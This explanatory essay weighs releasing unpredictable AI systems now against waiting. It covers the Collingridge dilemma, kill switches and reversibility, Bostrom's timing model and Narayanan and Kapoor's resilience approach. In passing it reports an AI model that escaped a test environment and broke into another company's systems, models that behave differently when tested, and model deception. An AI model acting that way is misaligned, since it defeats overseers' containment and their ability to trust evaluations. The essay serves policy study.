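# Deploying AI now or waiting: the arguments, and what off-switches and reversibility change

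## What the dispute is about

Developers regularly finish AI systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, and people disagree about when to deploy them. Some would put such systems into wide use straight away and deal with surprises as they come, while others would wait until someone understands the harms the systems could do. Deployment here means any real use of a system, whether by the public, by firms or inside the company that built it. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can halt a system that goes wrong, take it out of use and repair the harm it has already done.

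Suppose a firm has just finished a new model and plans to sell it as an agent, an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, rather than only answering questions. The firm's testers have spent six weeks on it. It scores well, refuses the dangerous requests they could think of, and has done nothing alarming. Customers are waiting. But nobody at the firm can confidently predict what the model will do once a million people give it work the testers never imagined. Should the firm release it on Monday?

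### What "unpredictable" means

Engineers build a model by setting up a training process that adjusts a vast number of internal values until the model's output scores well. The result is not random, but they do not write the model's abilities into it one by one, as they would write the functions of a payroll program. Even they learn what the finished model can do and where it fails partly by running it.

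The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Computer Weekly's article *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes the review's finding that new capabilities are often "difficult to predict, even for developers". It also quotes the review's warning about an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in the world. According to the review's press release, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two. A clean test record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

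The harm an AI model might do depends on the people who use it as well as on the model itself. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticises the habit of inferring a technology's effects from its internal properties, since people put new tools to uses their makers never planned and the tools have to work alongside many other systems. In Pethokoukis and Howell's *Regulating AI* (2024), Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, explained that a new medicine is easier to assess. It is fairly obvious that the people who might be harmed are those who take it, and there is a body of science from which to estimate a safe dose. With an AI model, testers may not know which harms to look for.

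Developers already have to decide whether to release models without knowing how dangerous they are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help a novice to develop weapons. They had not shown that the models would give this help, and they were even further from showing that the models were safe.

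Suppose that two directors of the firm read the same test results. One would release on Monday. He expects the remaining faults to be small, and he expects customers to find them within days and the engineers to fix them. He also thinks that delay would keep people from benefiting from the product. His colleague would wait. She agrees that most of the faults will probably be of that kind, but she is worried about one that goes unnoticed for a year or that nobody can fix afterwards. Both have read the data correctly, but they differ over how soon faults come to light, how hard it is to undo a release, and perhaps also whether it would be worse to release a model too early or to hold it back unnecessarily.

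### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, gave the classic statement of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive. He called this the dilemma of control, and most writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

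Collingridge's own example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Today those effects are well known, but changing the car takes decades. Collingridge called the 1908 situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the present one the "control horn".

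A technology gets harder to change partly because other things come to depend on it, so that changing it means changing them too, and partly because people acquire an interest in keeping it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, also sets out what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build generously, just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more energy, so the forecast appears to have been right. Something similar can happen to firms that build their daily work around an AI model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro, for *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the workflows built on it could break down overnight. This difficulty of changing an established technology is the control horn of Collingridge's dilemma, and it may arrive within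 a few years for AI, whereas it took half a century for the car.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He thought that people choosing a path for a new technology are so ignorant of the outcomes that they can't even estimate usable odds, so he advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. With such decisions, people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can remove that damage at small expense. He recommended keeping more than one technical option available and, where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that there is less to write off. He was wary of long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, since all of these make a mistake slow and costly to fix. He also worried about competition, because rivals racing to perfect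 one design stop looking for others.

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, only partly fits that list. The data centres behind it are as large and capital-intensive as anything Collingridge wrote about, but a company can change or replace a model on its own servers very quickly. How easy AI is to correct therefore depends a good deal on whether one means the data centres or the software.

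(Collingridge's word for ease of correction was "corrigibility". AI researchers use the same word for something else, a system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. "Reversibility" is the safer term for what he meant.)

Croy found a real gap in Collingridge's argument. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer cannot spend the whole budget on it. How much is worth spending depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could know at the start. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because no one knew there would be anything to monitor. Collingridge's argument therefore relies on the kind of prediction he had rejected. Croy answered that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car of 1990 was new, but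 people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. On this view, developers should make sure that at least some of the designs they pursue are easy to correct, but not all of them have to be.

Past experience also counts against the bleakest reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of it and finds that industrial countries have managed many technological risks well. Some of these successes involved new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine whose exhaust has familiar chemistry. Others involved systems such as civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers and operators built layers of precautions into the equipment and the daily routine. The article also lists harder cases, and general-purpose AI seems to fit all three kinds: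 risks that work through newly discovered mechanisms, risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and risks from capabilities that are diffuse and loosely defined.

Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cleaned them up later. Late control like this counts as a success only if nothing collapses or is damaged beyond repair before the rules are in place.

People on both sides of the AI dispute quote Collingridge with approval. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a Technology Liberation Front post by Adam Thierer, who advocates leaving innovators free to experiment, uses the same lines from the 1980 book as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a paper in favour of timely regulation. Those who focus on the first half of the dilemma will distrust early restraints because they rest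 on guesswork, while those who focus on the second half will distrust late ones.

### Stopping, withdrawing and undoing

Both of the firm's directors might say they want to be able to "turn it off". That phrase can mean three different things, and an everyday case shows how much they can differ.

Suppose a business lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The agent misreads one and sends an instruction to pay the wrong supplier. An employee notices at once and successfully halts the agent, but the money may still leave the account because the instruction is already in another system, which the halt doesn't affect. The business then has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop, as Gulf News pointed out in a similar hypothetical case. Likewise, halting an agent prevents further changes to customer records but does not correct the changes it has already made.

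*Stopping* means halting a running system, as the employee did. An off-switch, or kill switch, is any arrangement that lets people do this quickly. *Withdrawing* means taking a model out of use so that nobody can start it again. *Undoing* means repairing the effects the system has already had, in this case by getting the money back.

Withdrawal can be quick when a single company runs every copy of a model. In 2026 the US government issued an export control order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos and Fable. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone. But a company can withdraw only the copies it controls. If it has published a model's trained parameters (such a model has "open weights"), other people can keep running their own copies. Even a complete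 withdrawal does not undo the payments made or the code written while the model was in service.

Reversibility is the degree to which people can withdraw a deployment and undo its effects with bearable effort and loss. A good off-switch limits how much there is to repair, but it does not make a deployment reversible. An excellent off-switch did not make the invoice agent's deployment reversible, for example. By contrast, a tool that only drafts e-mails for a person to check could have a clumsy off-switch and still do little that anyone would need to undo.

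### Two rules for acting before the facts are in

Two competing general rules apply to cases like the firm's. The *precautionary principle* holds that possible serious harm justifies restraint even before anyone has proven the harm. In conversation with Pethokoukis, Howell described it as allowing not only bans but also release within tight limits after testing, or release with guardrails that keep any harm below a set level. Under *permissionless innovation*, people may try new technology freely unless someone shows that it does serious harm. Its supporters rely more on remedies after the event, such as product recalls and liability for negligence, than on prior approval.

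The first rule puts the burden of proof on the firm that wants to release its model, while the second puts it on the critic who wants to stop the release. Neither rule decides the case alone, because someone still has to judge how serious a possible harm must be to justify restraint and how much evidence is enough to show it.

### Why the question became urgent

AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two days later, members of Congress introduced the first of several shutdown bills, IT Brew reported in *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. In September Amodei called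 for a deliberate slowdown at the frontier. *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (The Indian Express, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google among those who agreed, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia among those who did not. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Amodei described the step to readers of his essay as proactive, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But their post also called further building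 "imperative" and cited gains in science, medicine and defence against cyberattacks, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

### Three positions

People who favor deploying now want the firm to release its model on Monday. They think the firm will learn more about the model's faults from real use than from further testing, and can fix most of them as they appear. A second camp would also allow the release, but would put much of the effort into resilience, society's capacity to absorb and repair harm from any source. People who favor waiting want the firm to keep the model out of wide use until it understands what harm the model could do, since some of that harm might be irreversible.

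## The case for deploying now and accepting surprises

The director who would release the model on Monday has several arguments, and his case can stand without all of them. Someone who thinks he is naive about history might still agree with him about what would be lost by waiting.

### Delay has victims

If a firm waits a year to release a model that hospitals would use to read scans, some patients whose tumours the model would have caught will be diagnosed too late, and nobody will ever know who they were. If the firm releases the model and it misses a tumour, the patient can be identified and may well sue. Supporters of early deployment think this difference makes firms and regulators too cautious, because people harmed by a delay usually can't complain.

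In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Adam Thierer objects to the precautionary principle mainly because of these unseen losses, which he says include growth and income as well as cures. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument more bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calling deaths a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was slowed down.

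One objection to deploying now is that waiting postpones most benefits without destroying them. If the release moves from Monday to March, an office has to wait until March for help drafting e-mails faster. But a patient who dies in February gains nothing from a March release, so for some people the loss from waiting is as permanent as any harm from a bad release. The number of such people depends on what the model can do for them, which is about as hard to predict on the day of release as the harms are.

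### Trial and error

Thierer's case for permissionless innovation starts from the same ignorance that worries the cautious director. Designers can't list in advance all the ways in which a complex product will fail, so a regulator who demands such a list gets a bad one, with harms that never happen and without some that do. People find the real faults by using the product, and then they repair it, make it cheaper and build something better. Thierer calls this the learning curve, and he thinks that a duty to prove safety first cuts it off. (Whether wider use really teaches people more about harms is a question that economists have modelled formally.)

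He also distrusts rules made in advance because governments rarely revisit them. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68% of US federal regulations. He would rely mainly on existing legal remedies that apply after harm occurs, including consumer-protection rules.

Thierer (2020), in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, gives an example of public reaction correcting a product. In 2013 Google launched smart glasses for $1,500. Privacy advocates objected, people started calling the wearers "Glassholes", and within two years Google had dropped the consumer version and kept one for workplaces. Thierer admits that the price or a lack of demand may also explain the failure. Either way, no licensing board was needed to discover that the public didn't want the glasses. It helped that Google could easily stop selling them and that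 hardly anyone depended on them.

Using a system can also make it more secure, because attackers and researchers expose weaknesses that the maker then repairs. In July 2026 about 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz, applied this argument to open-weight models in a public letter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reports the signers' argument that open models let more researchers look for flaws and patch them, while a few closed models are "single points of failure". The signers compared open models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

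The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a programmer can read open-source code line by line and see what a patch changes, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. Releasing a repaired version also doesn't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Outsiders who hold the weights can still run tests that the maker never thought of, so the letter has a point about finding faults, but it overstates how easily they can be fixed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also favour deployment, rely less on repairing the product and more on strengthening society's defences.

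Thierer's after-the-event remedies have limits too. A court can make a firm pay for a harm only if the victim can trace it to the firm and the firm has the money. That works for a faulty invoice agent but would not work for a disaster that cost more than the firm was worth.

### The exceptions Thierer allows

Thierer would make an exception to his rule and allow the strictest controls where a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons meet this test, and perhaps some of the algorithms that police use to profile people. He also accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technology. But he thinks most AI is nothing like a hand grenade and most of its failures will be mundane.

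How much the exception covers depends on the word "or" in the list. If any one item is enough, then an irreversible harm justifies restraint even when it is unlikely, and Thierer is much closer to the cautious director than either of them might expect. If the harm must also be highly probable, the exception will hardly ever cover a new frontier model, because nobody can put a reliable probability on what the model will do. In his 2020 chapter, Thierer lists the same conditions and says that people who want to slow a technology must show that those conditions are met.

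This test is hard to apply to the developers who could not rule out that their models would help a novice build weapons. The harm would be catastrophic, but nobody had shown that it was probable. Thierer would probably answer that critics must bear some burden of proof, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and a rule that blocked every imagined one would forbid everything. That is a fair point against a crude precautionary principle, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough when the harm would be permanent.

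### Past alarms

People have predicted ruin from new technology many times and have often been wrong. In his chapter, Thierer answers critics who long for the old days by pointing out that those days were full of hunger, poor hygiene and early death. People escaped that misery largely by inventing things. When an invention overwhelmed them for a while, they usually adapted and, as Thierer puts it, muddled through.

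This record has survivorship bias. If an earlier technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be around to count it as a failure, so anyone who looks back will find an unbroken record of survival, whether the technology was safe or people were lucky. The record also provides little evidence about technologies more powerful than the ones in it. *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft* summarises an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that trial-and-error innovation creates increasingly catastrophic risks as technology grows more powerful. And some alarms look silly in hindsight only because people acted on them. For example, flying is safe partly because engineers spent decades worrying about crashes.

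Still, survivorship bias hides only the disasters that would have left nobody to record them. Most of the harms the cautious director worries about are smaller, such as fraud or a fault that takes a year to clean up. Industrial countries have handled harms of that size fairly well, so Thierer's history is decent evidence about AI's ordinary failures but very weak evidence about extinction.

### Huang, the White House and the race with China

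Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Axios has called him AI's "anti-doom evangelist". In a July 2026 interview reported in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he called it "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He thought that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives and not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that hadn't happened. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, which was far less serious than extinction but would also have seemed like science fiction a few years earlier.

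Huang's view had hardened by September. A few weeks earlier, he had told AI companies to pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. In September, he told CBS News that there was a "0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030. He also said that predictions of extinction within a few years had no basis in science, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). He may be right about those predictions, but a probability of exactly zero has no scientific basis either.

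The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else". He added that companies should never ship a product that is unsafe or not ready. He saw no need for new AI laws, and Standart's *Шефът на Nvidia с прогноза за 2030* (2026) reports that he thinks companies are responsible for testing what they sell. A company can develop quickly and still release only what is ready, but it is hard to know when a model is ready, which is what the firm's two directors are arguing about.

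Donald Trump has also refused to slow AI down. When he and Huang discussed the warnings, Huang told him "you saw through all of that", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*. But as Axios notes, the administration pushes rapid adoption while treating some frontier systems as a national security risk, and its export control order had already kept foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's newest models.

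Much of the argument in Washington for moving fast is that Chinese firms will not wait if American firms do, and that the United States would then lose both the economic gains and the power to shape the technology. Huang told Axios that overreaction would slow adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. Chinese firms are real competitors. Lichtenberg ranks Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, among the most capable models anywhere.

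This argument conflates two ways a country can fall behind, though. Its firms can build weaker models, or its hospitals and factories can fail to use the models they have. Holding back one untested frontier model does little to slow adoption, since everyone can go on using the previous model. China's speed may also depend partly on America's. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a method called distillation. If the accusation is true, slower progress by American firms would also slow the firms that copy them. Those firms could still catch up and then overtake, so the worry remains, but it is a better argument against America stopping alone for years than against waiting six weeks.

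Huang is an odd spokesman for the race with China. He has said that "China will win the AI race", praised Chinese open models, and wants to sell chips in China. His own argument for going fast does not depend on what China does.

Huang also has a great deal of money at stake. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka kıyamet senaryoları gerçekçi değil, 2030'da dünyanın sonu gelmeyecek* puts Nvidia's value at $5.3 trillion. When CBS asked him about this financial interest, he answered that Nvidia's success depends on safe products. In an October podcast he played down Nvidia's dependence on the frontier companies, saying that they account for 25–30% of demand for its computing power and that another third or so comes from older kinds of computing, which would grow by 30–40% a year without them. Huxiu's *最新深度访谈，黄仁勋透露了哪些关键信息？* (2026) reports those figures from a conversation about whether AI is a bubble, so he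 also had a reason to reassure investors.

Huang makes the same accusation against the other side. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports his view that AI leaders who warn of doom have ulterior motives, and Huang told Axios that some companies hope for regulations that favor them. He may be right, since a large company can afford safety rules that would ruin a small competitor. But a financial interest, whether Huang's or theirs, is a reason to check an argument and does not refute it.

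### Bostrom's timing argument

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also favours speed in many cases, but he does not assume that the danger is small. He considers AI that could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, where the patient may die in surgery but will die of the disease without the operation. Some critics compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom prefers the surgery comparison because people are not safe without superintelligence either, since about 170,000 die every day.

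The paper counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Future generations get no weight. (The thought is not new to Bostrom's readers. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his 2014 book, already records that this perspective "favors speed".)

His simplest model compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence went well, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people would live another (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

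The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. Break-even means that average life expectancy is the same either way, and Bostrom doesn't recommend that anyone take a 97% risk. He notes that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date then amounts to a simple rule: wait until the risk has fallen to

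(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

and launch. With no safety progress, *r* is zero and the bar is the same 97%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the bar is about 19%, and if it removes half each year, about 3%.

A single year of waiting shows why. In the model, one person in forty dies during that year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth, the year's wait takes five percentage points off the risk, which is worth more than the lives it costs. If the risk starts at 5%, the same wait takes off only half a point, and the model recommends launching at once. Some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

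| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress favours launching early, because waiting gains little. Very fast progress also favours launching fairly early, because the work is soon done.

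The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the world's population, but the model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%. With the actual rate, the bar for launching at 10% yearly progress falls from about 19% to about 6%. The correction matters less for long delays, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

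The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. A 3% yearly discount on future life greatly reduces the value of the centuries after a successful launch, but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. At a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, this discount changes the advice from launching now to waiting 29 years. The waits get shorter when Bostrom assumes that future life is better than life today, and longer when he assumes that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before.

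### Why the same model recommends a late pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is built. Before that, researchers study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on the stronger one. Once they have the system itself, they can probe it in confinement and use its abilities to help them. Progress eventually slows as they run out of easy problems.

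In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% after that. The best policy is to pause for about nine months before full deployment if the risk today is 20%, and for 1.3 years if it is 50%. Waiting reduces the risk fastest in the months after the system arrives, so Bostrom would build it quickly and then hold it back briefly, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

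Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which is when the two fast stretches of progress end. The pauses are therefore short largely because of the schedule Bostrom assumed. If the system is available at once and the risk starts at 50%, doubling the later rate of progress from 5% to 10% a year lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 4.1. In another of his models, developers keep testing the system, launch sooner if it passes and wait longer if it fails, and this does better than any delay fixed in advance.

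Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected more to its moral starting point than to its calculations. One commented that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. The reader added that living people also care about what happens after them, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and does not endorse it as the whole truth. He also thinks that governments care far more about their current citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

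Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a heart patient accepts a risk for himself, while a company that launches superintelligence imposes one on everyone. The gains and risks also differ from person to person. Bostrom finds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. The people who decide may have different interests again. The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom can rightly reply that a ban also imposes a choice on people who never agreed to it, including the dying. But that is a reason to ask people what they want, and his model cannot show what they would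 answer.

Bostrom doesn't treat the paper as a policy recommendation, partly because a real pause could go wrong in ways that the model leaves out. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Development may move to secret or military projects, or chips and algorithms may keep improving so that progress jumps when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent. In the version he finds relatively attractive, the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions and resumes before a competitor catches up. This needs no regulator, but he puts any current lead at a few months, shorter than many of the pauses in his tables. A longer pause would need rivals to stop together, and he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

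## The case for deploying while building up society's defences

In Bostrom's simplest model, superintelligence arrives on a single launch date. Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, don't think any technology arrives like that. They expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to notice most harms and respond. They would let the firm release its model but would ask how hospitals, banks and power companies are preparing for it.

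### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so. They don't mean that its effects are predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had predicted did not happen. They think that even if models stopped improving today, nobody could predict AI's social effects three to five years from now.

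Before a new capability changes society, researchers must invent a method, companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use the products, and organisations must rearrange their work around them. Better models speed up only some of these steps. Factory owners gained little productivity from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they first had to rebuild their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

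People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do to treat sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this failure to explain why people who make high-stakes predictions, such as who will commit a crime, still mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods. The example also weakens their argument a little, because hospitals were using the tool before anyone caught the fault.

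Slow adoption delays harm because an AI system can do only as much damage as the work it is given allows. The firm's customers might at first let the new agent only read invoices, then let it prepare payments for an employee to approve, and let it pay suppliers by itself only after months without a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important work.

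This reasoning assumes that a system with a dangerous fault will show it while the stakes are low, but a model that can tell a test from real use might not. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models show some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help developers detect it. Their argument is also weaker for AI companies, which adopt new models much faster than hospitals do. Slow adoption gave no protection when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, because the model had no customers yet.

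### Controls outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect developers to train a model that nobody can misuse. Suppose a fraudster asks a model for a friendly e-mail to an accountant. Nothing in the request shows whether the e-mail is marketing or the start of a theft, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest people. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into defences closer to the victim, such as e-mail filters and browsers that block malicious sites.

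Supporters of this approach borrow controls for AI systems that act by themselves from older branches of engineering. Under *least privilege*, an agent gets access only to what its task requires. *Monitoring* alerts people when a system departs from its expected behaviour. A *circuit breaker* stops a system automatically once it crosses a preset limit. Stock markets introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. Designers can also make an agent's actions reversible.

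The business with the invoice agent could use all of these. It could let the agent pay only suppliers already in its records, halt it automatically if it sends more than £10,000 in an hour, and hold each payment for a day so an employee can cancel it. The agent would still misread invoices, but most of its mistakes would be small and easy to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works better than having a person approve every action, because either the person tends to start approving everything without checking or the business loses out to a less careful competitor. But each limit makes the agent less useful, so customers will be tempted to loosen it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the resulting errors to discourage most customers from loosening the limits too much, and they want regulation to deal with the rest.

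### Resilience in software security

Narayanan and Kapoor want society to build its resilience before harm occurs, and their main example is software security. In the early years of the internet, worms (malicious programs that spread from computer to computer) did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their own code more thoroughly and getting better at sending out fixes, while governments didn't restrict who could use a computer.

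A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human could match. Criminals can download them as freely as anyone else, but they have become mainly a defensive tool. A company can run a fuzzer on its own code, with full access to the system, before an attacker does. Once the company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, an attacker who finds the same flaw can't use it against them. Narayanan and Kapoor think language models can help defenders in the same way, which is one reason they would rather make powerful models widely available than restrict access to them.

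That advantage disappears when nobody installs the repair. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies often lack the staff to do so, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these organisations will be at risk. They propose paying security experts to look for flaws there too, and using AI to stage practice attacks. For biological weapons, they propose that sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and that governments track dangerous materials, because an attacker with good instructions still needs ingredients, equipment and practical skill. Nobody can protect people against a pathogen as quickly as they can patch a browser, so the biological plan relies far more on keeping attackers from getting one of the things they need.

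Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to learn more about AI's risks by requiring companies to report failures, protecting whistleblowers and funding research into how criminals really use AI. Bostrom's tables start from an assumed risk, such as 5% or 50%, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply such a figure, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They compare the danger of a powerful AI acting against its makers' intentions to the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The comparison favours their argument, because astronomers could measure the asteroid's path without making a collision more likely, while some of the evidence about powerful AI may come only from building and using it.

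### Why they distrust restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor use the word *nonproliferation* for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They object that these policies all rely on a single chokepoint. If thieves steal a model's weights, or someone finds a much cheaper way to train one, the protection fails everywhere at once, and a country that relied on it has few other defences.

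Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent ingredient, they argue, because the core techniques are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Advanced chips come closest, but they think export controls on chips do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. A government that wanted to keep those capabilities scarce would have to restrict open models and then paid access to closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

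They require stronger justification for a measure that aims to prevent harms nobody has demonstrated, burdens toolmakers rather than criminals, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later relented, and encryption now protects online banking.

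Restrictions can also deprive defenders of useful models. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models against its attackers in July 2026 and had to use Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release.

All this is good evidence that restrictions won't hold for long, but a short delay may still be useful. A three-month head start helps defenders a great deal if they use it to repair their systems, but hardly at all otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

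Their larger concession is that attackers don't have to wait for slow institutions. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital he attacks may take years to update its software. Slow adoption therefore protects people from accidents much better than from misuse, and may make misuse worse by delaying the defenders.

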